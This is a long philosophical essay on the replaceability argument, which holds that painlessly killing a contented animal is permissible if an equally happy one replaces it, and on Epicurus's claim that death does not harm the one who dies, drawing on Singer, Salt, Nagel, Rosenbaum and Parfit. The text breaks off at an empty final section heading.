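# The replaceability argument and whether painless killing harms its victim

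## What the argument claims and the three questions it raises

In moral philosophy, defenders of the replaceability argument hold that painlessly killing a being with a good life is permissible if this causes another being to exist whose life is at least as good as the life lost. Most of the discussion has concerned farm animals and the ethics of eating them, although the argument is not limited to animals. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued much earlier that death cannot harm the one who dies, which seems to lead to a similar conclusion.

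One case illustrates both the replaceability argument and the question of whether painless killing harms its victim. A farmer keeps a healthy, contented hen and kills it in its sleep, so quickly that it never wakes. She has room for only one hen, so killing it lets her breed another, which lives just as contentedly. Did the farmer do anything wrong?

### What the case leaves out

Almost every detail of the case is there to exclude a complicating factor. The hen feels no pain or fear, and neither the farmer nor any other animal misses it. Its life was good and would have stayed good, so nobody can defend the killing as a mercy. The second hen is a replacement because it would not have existed if the first had lived.

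Philosophers stipulate these things because ordinary killings are bad in several ways at once. As Delon explains in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, the utilitarian R. M. Hare assumed that the animals live happily so that he could separate the argument about killing from the argument about suffering. Peter Singer, the philosopher most closely associated with the replaceability argument, sets grief aside in a similar way. In a dialogue he wrote, he asks his daughter what would be wrong with painlessly killing the family dog, Max, so long as a puppy takes his place. The family's distress, he tells her, is only "a side effect of the killing". United Poultry Concerns, an advocacy group for farmed birds, retells the exchange in *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For* and objects that Max himself then becomes a side effect of his own death.

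The objection misunderstands the stipulation, which sets the family's grief aside to find out whether anything about Max himself counts against killing him. If their grief were the only reason not to kill him, a dog whom nobody loved would have no protection.

The stipulations also limit what a defender of meat eating can conclude from the argument. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) points out that the argument would not justify eating animals from factory farms, whose lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit. Delon adds that it does not apply to wild-caught fish or to game that breeds without human help, because the next animal's existence does not depend on killing the last. He finds that even small farms involve many practices that the case of the hen leaves out, such as castration and the separation of mothers from their young.

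### The argument in premises

Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, gives what he takes to be the best available version of the argument. Applied to the hen, it runs as follows:

1. If killing an animal with a good future will lead to the creation of another animal, which would not otherwise exist and whose life will be worth at least as much as the life lost, then the killing is permissible.
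2. Killing this hen will lead to the creation of such an animal.
3. Therefore, it is permissible to kill this hen.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the case makes premise 2 true by stipulation. That leaves premise 1.

"The life lost" means the rest of the first hen's life, since the farmer cannot take away the part it has already lived. *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?* (McMahan 2025) therefore compares that remainder with the whole of the second hen's life. Let *r* be the welfare the first hen would still have had, and *n* the welfare in the life or lives that replace it. The condition is that *n* ≥ *r*. Suppose the first hen had four good years left. A replacement that lives equally well for three years does not meet the condition. Two replacements in succession, each of which the farmer kills after two good years, meet it exactly, and the coop holds one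 contented hen throughout those four years, just as it would have if the farmer had spared the first. The argument can therefore serve as a defence of farming as a continuing practice, in which every animal dies young.

For a utilitarian, an equally good new life can make up for a killing only if it results from the killing and the killer could not have brought it about otherwise. Miguel illustrates this with a lynx that escaped from an animal park in Wales and was shot dead in November 2017. Imagine that another lynx at the park gave birth straight afterwards, and that the cub had a life as good as the one the dead lynx had lost. The birth would not excuse the shooting, because the cub would have been born anyway, and without the shooting both lynxes would have been alive. The farmer with room for only one hen meets both requirements, but a farmer with an empty coop next door does not, because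 that farmer could add a new hen without killing the first.

Miguel himself thinks the argument fails because of the requirement about consequences. Killing a hen does not by itself produce another, since someone has to breed the new hen, feed it and look after it. He proposes that the consequences of a sequence of actions are not consequences of any single action in the sequence. If so, the second hen's good life results from the killing and the breeding together, a utilitarian may not count it in favour of the killing, and premise 1 is false. In support, he describes a case in which someone saves a life and a stranger then commits a murder on the condition that the rescue has succeeded. It would be odd if the stranger's choice could make the rescue wrong.

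Few utilitarians will accept Miguel's proposal. When an anaesthetist puts a patient under so that a surgeon can remove a tumour, the proposal implies that the patient's recovery is not a consequence of the anaesthetic, which makes it hard to say what good the anaesthetist did. The farmer may also well have made one decision, to kill and replace, and it seems natural to judge that plan as a whole. Miguel anticipates this reply and grants that a utilitarian who evaluates whole sequences may still have to accept replaceability. He answers that such a utilitarian must explain how the rightness of a sequence bears on the acts within it. That demand is fair, but it doesn't refute a slightly different version of premise 1.

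### Which good counts, and whose

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leads to the most welfare overall, but they disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. Preference utilitarians hold that we should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, not pleasure as such. The difference matters here because a hen may enjoy its days without having any preference about whether it lives longer.

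They also disagree about whose welfare to count. On the total view, we should maximise the sum of welfare, whether by benefiting existing beings or by creating new ones. Singer says this view treats sentient beings like receptacles, where it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents go into another without a spill. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from someone who feels it. On the prior-existence view, we count only the welfare of beings who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The second hen exists only because the farmer killed the first, so its contentment cannot count in favour of the killing. McMahan finds the label "prior existence" misleading, and he has a point, since a chick that will hatch next month whatever the farmer does counts fully on this view, although it does not exist yet.

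These two disagreements are independent. Hedonists and preference utilitarians can each hold either the total view or the prior-existence view. McMahan argues that only the choice between these two views determines whether a utilitarian must accept replaceability. Singer long thought that the choice between hedonism and preference utilitarianism also mattered, because he believed that having preferences about their own future made some beings irreplaceable.

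In this debate, such a being is called a "person", which means a being of any species that is aware of itself as existing over time. Newborn infants are not persons in this sense, and great apes may be. The distinction matters because the premises above apply whatever sort of mind the victim has. The argument has the same form if the victim is a sleeping adult human instead of the hen, and an equally happy adult follows. Anyone who accepts the argument for the hen but rejects it for the adult has to explain how the two cases differ.

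### Harm, wrongness and compensation

People reacting to the farmer tend to mix up three questions. Was death bad for the first hen? If it was, is that what makes killing it wrong? And can the second hen's life make up for the loss of the first's?

Death does not hurt the hen, so if it is bad for the hen, it must be bad in some other way. The usual candidate is comparative harm, which means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. In *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, Carruthers gives the example of a rich uncle you have never heard of who leaves you millions, and a clever lawyer who cheats you out of the inheritance without your ever finding out. You don't notice the loss, but the lawyer has harmed you, because you would have enjoyed many things that you now will not. A hen that dies tonight likewise misses the good days it would have had. The obvious difference is that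 you still exist after your loss and the hen does not, and Epicurus bases his objection on this difference.

Carruthers also separates the harm of death from our reasons to fear it. People must be alive to get nearly everything they want for the future, so they have reason to fear death even if it does not harm them. The hen may well lack such reasons, but death might still harm it.

Whether killing is wrong is a further matter, since there are accounts of its wrongness that do not run through harm. Di Nucci (2016), in *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, compares versions of three:

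- the traditional view, which condemns every killing;
- the liberal view, on which it all depends on what the victim wants: a killing is wrong if it is unwanted, and otherwise not;
- the philosopher Don Marquis's view, on which killing is wrong because it takes away a valuable future.

He finds none of them satisfactory. Only Marquis's view rests on what the victim loses, and it also protects a hen most readily. The liberal view protects a hen only if the hen has some wish to stay alive, or if having no wish to die is enough. Carruthers adds a contractualist account, which derives moral rules from what rational agents could agree on. Such agents would rule out killing one another because it destroys their autonomy, whether or not death harms them.

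A defender of Epicurus can hold that murder is wrong. In *Epicurus, Death, and the Wrongness of Killing* (2010), Burley considers two ways to do so and finds it more promising to treat the wrongness of killing as a "basic moral certainty" that needs no support from the badness of death. This approach may work for people but is less promising for hens, since anyone who eats chicken with a clear conscience is evidently not certain that killing hens is wrong.

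Compensation raises a different problem because the benefit goes to a different hen from the one killed. Delon distinguishes two ways in which a good life might offset an early death. On the first reading, the animal itself benefits overall, since a short happy life is better for it than no life at all. On the second, the animal may suffer an uncompensated harm, but the benefit to the world outweighs it. The second hen matters only on the second reading. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, likewise separates replacement from the claim that an animal has no complaint against an act without which it would never have lived. That claim concerns the future animals that farmers breed in response to a purchase of meat, not the animal already killed to supply it. One could accept the claim while denying that any animal can replace another.

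Even if new lives do count, they may not count as much as existing ones. Harman's *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011) discusses a view on which our reasons against harming are stronger than our reasons to benefit. If that view is right, an equally good replacement is not enough to make up for a killing. A comparison from McMahan casts doubt on the one-for-one exchange even when no one is killed. Suppose we could either save a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, or cause a new person to exist who would live to 60. Each choice yields sixty years of good life. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the existing one, and most readers will agree with him, at least about persons.

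### Where Epicurus and the utilitarians part

Both Epicurus's argument and the utilitarian one seem to support the farmer, but they differ if she kills the hen in its sleep as before and does not replace it. For an Epicurean, this changes nothing for the hen, because death does not harm it in either case. For a utilitarian who holds the total view, total welfare is lower by *r*, and other things being equal the farmer has done wrong. If death does not harm the victim, no replacement is needed for the victim's sake, so the need for a replacement implies that something was lost.

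Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two routes. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that the animals we eat "are never the worse for being dead". Delon reads him as endorsing a version of the replaceability argument. That reading seems generous, because Bentham mentions no second animal in the passage Delon quotes. He relies on the claims that animals do not dread their future and that slaughter is usually quicker than a natural death, which puts him closer to Epicurus. By contrast, when Singer sets out the replaceability argument, he describes a loss that meat eaters cause one animal and a benefit they give the next.

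A utilitarian can answer that the loss need not be a loss to anyone in particular, because on the total view what matters is how much welfare there is, regardless of whose life it occurs in. So someone can accept both arguments. They might agree with Epicurus that the hen is no worse off for being dead, and still insist on a second hen to keep total welfare from falling. But they would then have to accept that, apart from side effects, killing a hen with four good years ahead of it is morally equivalent to declining to breed a hen that would have had four good years.

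Epicurus's conclusion creates more trouble for the prior-existence view. On that view, the second hen's life cannot help justify killing the first. But if death takes nothing from the first hen, nothing weighs against the farmer's convenience, and she may kill it without replacing it. Anyone who thinks she wronged the hen by depriving it of its future therefore has to show both that death took something from it and that a second hen cannot make up for that loss.

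## Epicurus's argument that death harms no one, and the reply from deprivation

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought that the fear of death was the main cause of human unhappiness. Mitsis writes in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life* that Epicurus believed this fear drives people to compete for power, prestige and money, and that they could be happy only if they stopped seeing death as an evil. Epicurus meant his arguments to comfort people, but Wareham points out in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death* that if death does not harm the one who dies, a killer does the victim no direct harm.

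### Two arguments in one letter

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus urges a follower to stop treating death as any concern of ours. Everything good or bad depends on our being aware, he argues, and death takes all awareness away. He adds that while we exist death has not come, and that once it has come we no longer exist. The two remarks suggest different arguments. The first concerns experience:

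1. Nothing is bad for someone unless they experience it.
2. The dead experience nothing.
3. Therefore, being dead is not bad for the dead.

The second concerns existence:

1. Nothing is bad for someone unless they exist when it happens.
2. The dead do not exist.
3. Therefore, being dead is not bad for the dead.

Someone who thinks that secret slander harms its victim must reject the first argument, but can still accept the argument from existence and hold that slander harms only the living. *Death* (2009), a chapter in a handbook on Epicureanism, treats the argument from existence as the main one. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, finds a further argument in the same passage, that there is no time at which death could be bad for us.

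All these arguments assume that death is the end of us, and they concern being dead rather than dying. Dying can hurt, and Epicurus never denied it. But the farmer's hen dies painlessly in its sleep, so the only question is whether being dead is bad for it.

### Rosenbaum's defence

Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, set out to give Epicurus the sound defence that he thought nobody had provided since the philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked the argument in 1970. His reconstruction draws on both remarks in the letter:

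- (A) Something is bad for a person only if that person can experience it at some time.
- (B) So being dead is bad for a person only if that person can experience being dead.
- (C) A person can experience only what begins before their death.
- (D) Being dead does not begin before death.
- (E) So nobody can experience being dead, and being dead is not bad for the one who is dead.

(D) is true by definition, and (B) and (E) follow from the others, which leaves (A) and (C).

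Rosenbaum supports (C) by arguing that we experience something only if it can affect us, that effects come after their causes, and that nothing can affect a person who has ceased to exist. The philosopher Harry Silverstein had argued that future events are as real as events in distant places, so people can have feelings now about their own deaths. Rosenbaum answers that having feelings about an event is different from experiencing it. In the early 1940s, Britons dreaded a Nazi invasion that they never experienced, because it never came. (C) seems secure given what Rosenbaum means by "experience".

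(A) is more doubtful. Rosenbaum argues for it from examples. A dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony cannot be bad for someone who is completely deaf, and the stench of a cigar cannot be bad for someone born without a sense of smell. He infers that nothing is bad for people who cannot experience it. But a dreadful performance is bad because of how it sounds, so it can be bad only for someone who hears it. If the performance is superb, the deaf person misses the pleasure of hearing it, and that is bad for her. Those who think that death is bad for us usually mean that it deprives us in this way, and Rosenbaum's examples do not bear on that kind of badness.

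Rosenbaum chose the word "can" in (A) carefully. Nagel had described a man whose friends betray him and who never finds out. That case refutes the claim that only what we actually experience can be bad for us, but it does not refute (A), because the man could have found out. Cyr reports John Martin Fischer's amended version, in which the friends post a guard, White, who will stop any word of the betrayal from reaching the man. The betrayal still seems bad for him, although he cannot discover it.

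Neither version does much to show that death harms the hen, since hens have no reputation to lose, and a strict hedonist will deny that a betrayal matters if it never deprives its victim of any pleasure. Carruthers's example of an inheritance stolen without the victim ever finding out is a better model because the victim loses enjoyment.

Rosenbaum replies that when creditors take someone's business, the owner still exists afterwards without it, whereas death leaves nobody behind to be without anything. He therefore asks for a special reason to count death as a bad loss.

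### Harm as a subtraction

Nagel's answer was that death is bad for us because of the good life it takes away. Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley later made this deprivation account more precise. Wareham quotes Bradley's general rule that the value of an event for someone is the value of their actual life minus the value their life would have had without the event. For a harmful event the result is negative, so to measure the harm we can reverse the subtraction:

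harm of a death = value of the life the victim would have had − value of the life the victim actually had

Suppose each contented year of the hen's life is worth 10 units of pleasure. It has lived for two years and would live for four more. Its life as a whole is worth 20 units if the farmer kills it tonight and 60 if she spares it. The harm of killing it is therefore 60 − 20 = 40 units, which is the quantity *r* that a replacement's life must match. If the hen instead faced a painful illness worth −5 and then death, its life would be worth 15 if spared. The harm would then be 15 − 20 = −5, so killing the hen would benefit it.

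The formula applies to other events as well as death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes it as the most widely accepted account of our interests and applies it to a cup of coffee. If a life with the coffee is worth 100 and the same life without it is worth 90, drinking the coffee was worth 10. This gives Rosenbaum the reason he asked for. We already judge ordinary events by comparing how a life goes with how it would otherwise have gone, and we can judge a death the same way.

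Silverstein objected that the comparison makes no sense because it requires us to assign a value to the time when the victim is dead, and even a value of zero begs the question against Epicurus. Feldman replied that we compare two whole lives. The hen's actual life contains 20 units and its longer life would have contained 60, and neither total includes a value for the time when the hen is dead.

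Choosing which longer life to use in the comparison is harder. Wareham imagines that a bus instantly kills Gretel, who is twenty. If we imagine only the smallest change that would have prevented her death at that moment, she might have lived just a few seconds longer, and then her death deprived her of only those seconds. McMahan describes the criteria people seem to use when they choose a comparison, but he does not claim that reason requires them. Wareham proposes that we describe the event more broadly. We want to know how bad it was for Gretel that the bus hit and killed her, so we should imagine that it never hit her.

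The choice matters in farming. If the farmer would otherwise have killed the hen tomorrow, then by being killed tonight it loses one day. The farmer's defender could say this every evening, and the hen would never lose more than a day. On Wareham's approach, we should describe the event as the farmer's killing the hen while it is young, so the loss is again four years. But even on his approach, if Gretel had an aneurysm that would have killed her a week later, the bus took only a week from her. Similarly, a hen loses little when one farmer kills it just before a second farmer would have. Many people will think this understates the harm, but it doesn't support Epicurus, who held that the harm is zero in every case.

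The formula also counts each lost year at full value, no matter how weakly the victim's present mind is connected to it. McMahan later proposed giving less weight to years to which the mind is less strongly connected.

### Cicero's complaint

Although being dead involves neither pleasure nor pain, the Roman writer Cicero complained, as Mitsis recounts, that nothing could be more at odds with Epicurus's hedonism than the claim that death involves no loss. If pleasure makes us happy, more time in a pleasant state will make us happier, and death cuts that time short.

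Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, argues that Epicurus's premises do not show that death is no worse for us than living on. If only pleasure is good in itself, only pain is bad in itself, and both stop at death, it follows only that death is not bad *in itself*. Wareham compares death with a vaccination, which does us good by preventing a painful disease even though the injection is not pleasant. Death can similarly harm us by preventing pleasures, even though being dead is not painful. Philosophers who reject hedonism have other replies to Epicurus, but Wareham prefers this one because it shows that the argument fails even if we accept his premises.

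Cicero's complaint also applies to Bentham, who, as Voorhoeve notes, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. By that measure, a hen with six pleasant years has a better life than a hen with two, so it is hard to see how Bentham could say that the animals we eat are never the worse for being dead. He might reply that most of them would soon have died more painfully, but that is a claim about their prospects, and it is not true of the farmer's hen.

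### When death is bad, and for whom

Even if the subtraction makes sense, an Epicurean can ask when the hen is worse off. It was perfectly contented until it died, and afterwards it no longer existed. If everything bad for someone must be bad for them at some time, and there is no time when death is bad for them, then death isn't bad for them.

In *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, Frugé lists philosophers' answers to the question of when death is bad for us. Some say it is bad before it happens, which would mean that a contented hen's death was already bad for it the day before it was killed. Others say death is bad eternally, at the moment it happens, or over a combination of times in life and after it. Bradley says it is bad afterwards, during the time when the victim would have been enjoying life. This makes death resemble an ordinary injury, since a broken leg is bad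 for us while we would otherwise have been walking. But Bradley then has to say how well off the hen is in a year when it does not exist, so his view again faces Silverstein's objection.

The better answer is that not every harm occurs at a particular time. The hen's actual life contains 40 fewer units of pleasure than the life it would have had, and this fact no more needs a date than the fact that two years are fewer than six. Treating death as a harm without a date makes it different from most injuries. This counts against the answer, but only slightly, because death differs from most injuries anyway.

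The Epicurean can still insist that the loss belongs to nobody. *Death does not harm the one who dies*, a recent defence of this view, argues that there is no one to harm. Nagel thought that the loss belongs to the person who was alive, since we pity the man who died and not his corpse. To show that victims need not be able to appreciate their own misfortune, he imagined an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. We pity the adult, although the injured person has no complaints.

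Cyr describes how Martha Nussbaum first objected that Nagel's example gets some of its force from the damaged person who is still there, and later made some concessions. She found it plausible that burning Virgil's *Aeneid* at his death, as he reportedly asked, would have mattered to how his life went, because his life's work would have come to much less. A convinced Epicurean will deny that it would have mattered to Virgil. Fischer calls this a stalemate, and further examples seem unlikely to end it.

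Frugé asks what an Epicurean must believe about value in general to rule out the deprivation account. The account is consistent with the modest and plausible principle that things can be good or bad for us in themselves only while we exist. All the hen's pleasures, actual and possible, occur while it is alive, and on that account death is bad only because it prevents some of them. To rule the account out, the Epicurean has to deny that the pleasures of the longer life count at all.

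An Epicurean might first say that possible goods count for us only if they would come at times when we actually exist. Frugé tests this on a hiker who drives to the start of the Appalachian Trail and dies of a stroke in the car park. Had he lived, he would have enjoyed almost all of the hike and then died of an infected blister. On this view, the longer life is better than the shorter one if he takes the hike, but the two are equally good if he dies in the car park. Which life is better should not depend on which one happens, so Frugé offers the Epicurean a more uniform principle, the "anti-modal existence condition". Under this principle, only what actually happens during our lives can be good or bad for us, so merely possible goods have no value that death could take away.

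Frugé rejects this principle as well, because nobody could make decisions by it. When we wonder whether to cook shepherd's pie, lasagna or quiche, we assume that each would be good if we cooked it. On the anti-modal condition, only the dish we will in fact cook can have any value. He argues that the weaker principle has the same problem, since even small decisions affect how long we live in ways we cannot foresee, and so choosing well means comparing lives of different lengths.

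This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the Epicurean, and it applies to hens even though they don't plan their meals. A farmer deciding whether to buy better feed compares the lives her hen might lead. If merely possible pleasures are worth nothing to the hen, the farmer can't say that the feed she decides against would have been better for it.

*Epicureanism and Death* objects, on the Epicurean side, that the deprivation account relies on intuitions about one individual existing in several possible worlds, and that its defenders have not spelled these out. The objection is fair, but anyone who chooses between two courses of action relies on the same intuitions. Other Epicureans compromise by accepting that more life can be good for us while denying that death can be bad for us. This concedes all that the hen's defender needs, because if four more years would have been good for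 the hen, the farmer prevented something good for it, whether or not we call this a harm.

### The time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, who followed Epicurus, added an argument from the past. In *De Rerum Natura* he recalls the wars with Carthage, when all humankind trembled over who would rule, and says that we felt nothing of them because we did not yet exist. We will feel just as little when we are dead. Mitsis distinguishes this from a later passage, in which Lucretius calls the time before our birth a mirror of the time after our death and challenges our wish for a longer life. If we don't mind having missed the centuries before we were born, it seems that we do not value length of life as such and have no reason to mind missing the centuries to come.

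Nagel replied that death deprives us of time we would otherwise have had, whereas nobody could have come into existence much earlier than they did, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Rosenbaum objected that if the time of our birth is essential to who we are, the time of our death must be too. This is unconvincing, since whenever a doctor saves a patient, the same person lives longer. But there are other objections to Nagel's claim. Fischer points out that a clinic could freeze a fertilised egg and thaw it many years later, and the resulting person could have been born sooner. Mitsis adds the case of a man of thirty who learns that his adoption agency made a mistake and that he is only twenty-nine. He has lost a year of his past without any doubt about his identity, yet he would mind far more if he learned he would die a year early.

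Perhaps it is rational to care more about the future than about the past. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have one hour of it later today. He would hope that he had already had the ten hours. Anthony Brueckner and Fischer described a similar case involving pleasure. If a drug causes an hour of delight and then amnesia, we would rather have the hour tomorrow than have had it yesterday. On their view, death is bad because it deprives us of future goods that it is rational to care about. An Epicurean will say that this preference for the future is the irrational habit Lucretius wanted to expose.

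The hen has no attitude to the year before it hatched, so Feldman's reply fits it better than one based on rational attitudes. He accepts the symmetry and concludes that a late birth can be bad for us too. If the farmer could have hatched the same egg two years earlier, and the hen would still have died on the same day, it would have had two more good years, so the delay deprived it of 20 units. Cyr finds it hard to believe that his own late birth was bad for him. A simple explanation is that being born earlier would usually move a life to an earlier date without making it longer, whereas dying later does make it longer. We therefore seldom have reason to regret a late birth, and Lucretius's comparison does not show that an early death deprives us of nothing.

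### Whether a complete life can be improved

Epicurus did not accept the reasoning behind Cicero's complaint. In one of his *Key Doctrines*, he claims that infinite and finite time contain equal pleasure, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. Mitsis thinks Lucretius meant his mirror to support this claim.

Voorhoeve has recently defended Epicurus's view while, unusually, accepting the deprivation account. On his reading, the greatest pleasure is a tranquil state that we reach by reasoning well and wanting only what we can be confident of getting. A sage who has reached it still enjoys cheese, conversation and philosophy, but he wants them only on the condition that he is alive, and has no desire to stay alive to have more of them. He lacks what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living. Voorhoeve adds that something can be bad for a reasonable,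 well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of that adult's desires. More time would therefore not improve the sage's life, so on the deprivation account his death does not harm him.

The defence is consistent, but Voorhoeve admits that it requires the sage to avoid deep attachments to vulnerable people and any serious commitment to projects that might fail. It also makes death harmless for far fewer people than Epicurus seemed to promise. It implies nothing about people who are not Epicureans, and death can still be bad for an Epicurean who has not yet become tranquil, as the ancient Epicurean Philodemus recognised when he wrote that some young people die miserably.

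A hen, like the sage, may well have no desire to go on living, but Voorhoeve's principle does not imply that the hen's life is complete, because he limits it to reasonable adults. He does this so that death can be bad for a small child who has no desires about the future yet. The child will acquire such desires and the hen may never do so, but anyone who holds that death can be bad for the child and not for the hen must explain why this difference matters if both would have enjoyed the years they lose.

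### Painless murder

Imagine a hermit with no family or friends and thirty good years ahead of him. Someone who wants his cabin kills him painlessly in his sleep, and nobody ever finds out. Most people think that this is murder and that the hermit is its victim. On the deprivation account, the killing harms him because he loses those thirty years. An Epicurean who denies that it harms him has to explain in some other way why it is wrong.

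Grief and fear among survivors explain part of what is wrong with most murders, and Rosenbaum stresses that a death may be bad for others even if it is not bad for the one who dies. But these effects can't explain what is wrong with killing the hermit, because nobody knows of the death and so nobody grieves or is afraid. An Epicurean is also badly placed to appeal to the fear of death, since he regards it as a mistake. If that fear were the only thing wrong with killing, teaching people not to fear death would be as good a remedy as refraining from killing.

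In Epicurus's theory of justice, as Voorhoeve describes it, the tranquil person abstains from harming others and respects the conventions that assign property. If death is no harm, a rule against harm does not forbid painless killing, so people would have to agree on a separate rule against killing. Those who want to stay alive would certainly ask for one, and an Epicurean who lives among them has good reason to accept it. This is probably Epicurus's best answer, because the killer breaks the rule even if nobody finds out. It is less clear why an Epicurean should keep the rule when breaking it leaves no living person worse off. The rule also covers only those who can take part in agreements or whom the parties choose to include, so abandoned infants and hens depend on the parties' goodwill.

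The Epicurean might instead condemn the killer's character. Someone who kills for a cabin has let his desires grow beyond what he needs, and by Epicurus's standards he will probably live anxiously. That may be true, but it is a complaint about how the killer's own life goes. If we call him callous towards the hermit, we need to say what he was callous about. The natural answer is that he did not care what the hermit would lose, but the Epicurean has ruled that out. The farmer's character is even harder to criticise, because she wants food, and Epicurus counted the desire for food as natural and necessary.

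Voorhoeve's version handles the case of the hermit better, because it allows that death harms anyone who is not a tranquil sage. But if the hermit is a sage, killing him deprives him of nothing, and the Epicurean must again appeal to agreements and character to explain why the killing is wrong.

Rosenbaum concludes that being dead is not bad *for* the dead person, but he also allows that it might be bad without being bad for anyone. The Epicurean could then say that the murder leaves the world with thirty fewer good years, and that this is bad even though the hermit is no worse off. This condemns the killing even if there are no mourners, agreements or witnesses. But if the loss is not the hermit's, the killer could make up for it completely by making sure that another person came into existence and had thirty good years.

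## The claim that farmed animals owe their lives to meat eaters, 1896 to 1979

Defenders of meat used this argument long before philosophers stated it precisely. In *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), the British essayist Leslie Stephen called the argument from humanity, meaning kindness to animals, the weakest argument for vegetarianism. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, adding that if all the world were Jewish there would be no pigs at all. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie repeated the point about pigs and asked whether a vegetarian world would have any sheep or cattle that were well fed and safe from starvation.

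Stephen's remark is ambiguous. If "the pig" is an animal now in its sty, it will be killed because people want bacon, and it would be better off if they stopped wanting it. If he meant pigs as a kind, the demand for bacon does keep their numbers up, but a kind of animal doesn't enjoy anything. The food writer Michael Pollan, whom Delon quotes, is more open about which he means. He writes that chickens depend for their well-being on the people who eat them, and explains that he means the species and perhaps not the individual chicken. Singer reads Stephen more charitably, as weighing the loss to one animal against the benefit to the next.

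### Salt's replies

The vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt answered Stephen and Ritchie that December, in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). He imagines Stephen congratulating a pig's carcass in a butcher's window. In Salt's scene, Stephen has benefited this pig by eating part of its predecessor, and will benefit a pig not yet born by eating part of this one. The joke gets the economics right, since buying bacon pays for the next pig but doesn't benefit the one already killed.

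Salt then has the pig reply that nobody asked it whether it wanted to be born, and that it never agreed to be slaughtered in return for being given life. The pig adds that the philosopher decided to eat pork first and looked for a moral reason afterwards, and that in any case pigs live in filth and die barbarously. This last complaint is about how farmers treated pigs in 1896, and the suspicion about Stephen's motives, even if fair, doesn't show that his argument is bad. The point that the pig never agreed to the exchange is more serious, and Salt returned to it for almost thirty years.

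Salt's best-known reply to the argument is his 1914 essay "Logic of the Larder", whose title became a common name for the argument. (A larder is a household's store for food, traditionally for meat.) People still use the argument. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes it as a response to those who say that we should give up animal products now that we can live well without them. In the passage that Delon quotes, Salt objects that the same reasoning would justify breeding animals for any profit or pastime if they were fairly happy, and would apply to humans too. He also thinks the argument rests on a fallacy. Someone who already exists may feel that he would rather have lived than not, but Salt says he cannot argue "as if from the abyss of the non-existent", because nothing is good or bad for someone who does not exist.

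*A Metaphysic of the Larder* (Salt 1923) collects examples of the argument. In an 1883 parliamentary debate on pigeon-shooting, Sir Herbert Maxwell claimed that a "blue rock" pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a pigeon in existence, not a pigeon before existence. Fox-hunters made Maxwell's argument about foxes, and vivisectors made it about the guinea pigs they bred. Salt also cites Lucretius, who asked what harm there could be in never having been born and wrote in the same lines that whoever has been born must want to go on living while pleasure lasts. These lines support Salt's view because they imply that a contented pig has something to lose by dying, even though it would have missed nothing if it had never been bred.

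Salt's objections are strongest against the idea of a bargain. We cannot make a contract with an animal before it exists, and causing it to exist does not entitle us to treat it as we like, just as parents have no such right over their children. But the utilitarian version of the argument does not depend on a bargain or on gratitude. On the total view, the next pig's happiness counts whether or not the pig is better off than if it had never been born.

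The total view is also stricter than Salt feared. Someone who thinks the pigeon owes its breeder for its life could justify any treatment that leaves that life barely worth living. A utilitarian has to choose the best available option, so shooting the pigeons is wrong if the breeder could let them live on without making anyone else worse off.

### Why Singer changed his mind

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer sided with Salt. According to Delon, Singer changed his view while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), influenced by arguments Derek Parfit was then developing.

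Salt's position seems to excuse too much. Suppose a breeder could produce a bird whose legs would hurt all its life, whatever anyone did for it. If we can't argue from the standpoint of the non-existent, we can't say that the bird would have been better off if nobody had bred it. Yet breeding it is surely wrong. Salt could answer that the bird's pain is bad once the bird exists, and that the breeder could foresee it. But then the happy pig's enjoyment is also good once the pig exists, and just as foreseeable. Singer thought that if creating a miserable being is bad, it is hard to explain why creating a happy one is not good. In 2006 he and Jim Mason still wrote that sound explanations of the difference are extraordinarily difficult to find.

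Parfit contributed the Non-Identity Problem, which arises when an act that seems to make someone's life worse also determines who will exist. Singer explains it with two women. The first is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life considerably worse, though still worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it. The second woman is not yet pregnant, but she has a temporary condition that will give any child she conceives within three months the same defect, and no treatment will help. If she waits, her child will be healthy. Neither woman bothers to follow her doctor's advice.

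Most people judge that both women acted wrongly, and equally so if waiting was no harder than taking the pill. The first woman's child can complain that it would have been healthy if she had taken the pill. If the second woman had waited three months, she would have conceived a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so her child has no such complaint. She can truthfully tell it that it never had a chance of existing without the defect and that its life is worth living, so she has not made anyone worse off.

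If she nevertheless did wrong, the reason must involve the healthy child she could have had. The prior-existence view doesn't count that child, because its existence depended on her choice. Singer concludes that we have to move towards the total view, and therefore closer to replaceability.

The third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011) adds an example about climate change. If we keep burning cheap fuel, people a few centuries from now will have worse lives than if we stop. But the two policies would lead different people to meet and have children, so after a few generations different people would exist. We could leave them a letter explaining that if we had stopped, they would never have been born. Singer thinks the letter would not excuse us. He recalls Salt's warning about the abyss of the non-existent and asks, "But why not?"

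### What the two women leave open

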